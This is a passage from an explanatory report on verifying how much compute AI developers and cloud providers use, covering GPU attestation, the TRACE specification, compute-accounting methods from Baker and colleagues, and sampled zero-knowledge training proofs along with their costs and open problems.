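AccTEE was designed for a provider and customer who distrust each other. If they cooperate against a regulator, they can't easily falsify the log of a job inside the enclave, but they can run another job outside it, and the regulator would receive an accurate log that left out most of the work. Trusted metering therefore has to cover every accelerator at a site, or a checker has to compare the logs with the site's capacity.

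### What does a GPU's signature prove?

Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell accelerators have their own trusted execution environments, a form of protection called confidential computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it as usable today "at a limited scale" for less sensitive work.

Each chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer, Nvidia. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report that includes the number and fingerprints of its internal software and settings. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The checker can use Nvidia's public certificates and reference values to confirm that the report came from a genuine chip running approved internal software.

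This would help with some problems in provider statements. A provider could not invent 1,000 chips or pass off a cheaper model as an H100. If two cloud providers claimed the same chip, the checker would see the same identity twice. The checker could also repeat the test at random times to build up evidence that the chips were present throughout a rental.

But the report only identifies the chip and its software. It doesn't record how much work the chip has done. An H100 that has been idle for a month and one that has trained a model all month can return reports that differ only in the chips' identities and the random numbers.

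Measuring training compute would also require the chip to sign a protected count of its operations. A checker could read this count at the start and end of a month and add up the increases for all the chips. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would add about 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. Accelerators already have performance counters, but these do not provide a signed total. On the H100, Nvidia disables them in the standard confidential mode because an attacker might use them to learn about the protected data.

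With a signed counter, the checker would still have to determine which operations belonged to which model, and whether the chip had repeated some to save memory. The checker would also need a reading from every chip.

The manufacturer's independence matters too. Nvidia has agreed to invest in OpenAI, so the company that vouches for the hardware may have an interest in the developer's success. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and a signature from a TPU or Trainium chip would depend on keys that the cloud provider controls. Such a signature could protect a record from tampering by the provider's ordinary staff, but it would be much less convincing evidence that the company had not falsified the record.

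A newer standard has similar limits. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing software, announced that it had contributed a specification called TRACE to the Linux Foundation. TRACE is a common format for hardware-backed records of the software an AI system ran, the policies that applied, the kinds of data involved and the tools the system used. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among its founding collaborators. The specification and example software are available, but the announcement doesn't mention a count of operations. TRACE could confirm that a provider ran an approved metering program, but someone would first have to build one suitable for large clusters.

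### How ready are the newer proposals?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how countries could check each other's large-scale AI work even if one of them was determined to cheat. This is harder than checking a company's report to its own government. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed when published.

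One of Baker and colleagues' goals is "compute accounting", which means checking that a known data centre has no large undeclared uses. (Heim and colleagues use the same term for estimating how much compute a customer consumed.) A provider could declare the uses in a statement, but Baker and colleagues want evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's honesty, and they describe three technical sources for it.

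Security features inside the chips could record traces of the chips' work for confidential analysis. Devices attached to network cables could copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure power use, and a separate, trusted group of computers could rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that they were real. The checker would then compare the total for the declared jobs with the total estimated from the sensor readings. If the readings implied 18 million busy hours and the verified jobs accounted for only 12 million, the checker would ask about the other six million.

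Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around all three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. For power sensors, the unsolved problems include predicting how efficiently a given job should run on a particular cluster, which a checker needs in order to convert a power reading into an amount of compute. Network devices and chip features need new hardware or much better security.

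The methods that rely on people are closer to being ready for use. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but say it is unclear how well they would work because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff have a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues list financial audits among their supplementary methods, which they consider less robust. SOC 1 reports and comparisons of revenue and costs seem to belong in that category when the two companies might be colluding.

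#### Zero-knowledge training proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 FLOP without showing anyone the model or its data. Others could then check the proof mathematically instead of relying on the provider's word.

Existing zero-knowledge proof systems are much too slow to verify a full training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes one that needs about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps one after another would take almost eight years. The paper also cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run this way would multiply its cost by about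 500,000.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check only a random sample of the training steps. Before training starts, the developer publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the model's design, its starting parameters and the training data. During training, the developer's chips publish fingerprints of intermediate results, and a device that the auditor owns records fingerprints of the messages between machines. The developer can't later change any of this data without changing the fingerprints.

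The auditor then picks steps at random. For each one, the developer reloads the saved parameters, repeats the step, and produces a proof that the results match both the published fingerprints and the recorded messages. If a developer had faked 1 per cent of the steps and every challenge to one exposed it, 300 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one faked step. The developer could also prove a running limit on compute, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see as the first practical use.

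They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time, which ordinary training does not do. In tests on eight H100s, the overhead from this was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a small model. Nobody has measured the total overhead for a large run, and one common way of dividing a model among chips needs new software to avoid a much greater slowdown.

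The proposal is therefore a research plan, not a system a regulator could use now. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Interest in the field is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026 (2026)* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and other ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

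Even the first working version would leave out a lot of current training. The design covers pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token. It also can't monitor messages between chips inside the same machine.

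A checker would still need the provider's records alongside a training proof, because the proof covers only the run that the developer chooses to prove. If the hypothetical developer proved that its declared run used six million accelerator-hours, the provider's assignment log would still show 22 million. The checker would need an explanation for the other 16 million, and would still have to decide whether to trust the log.
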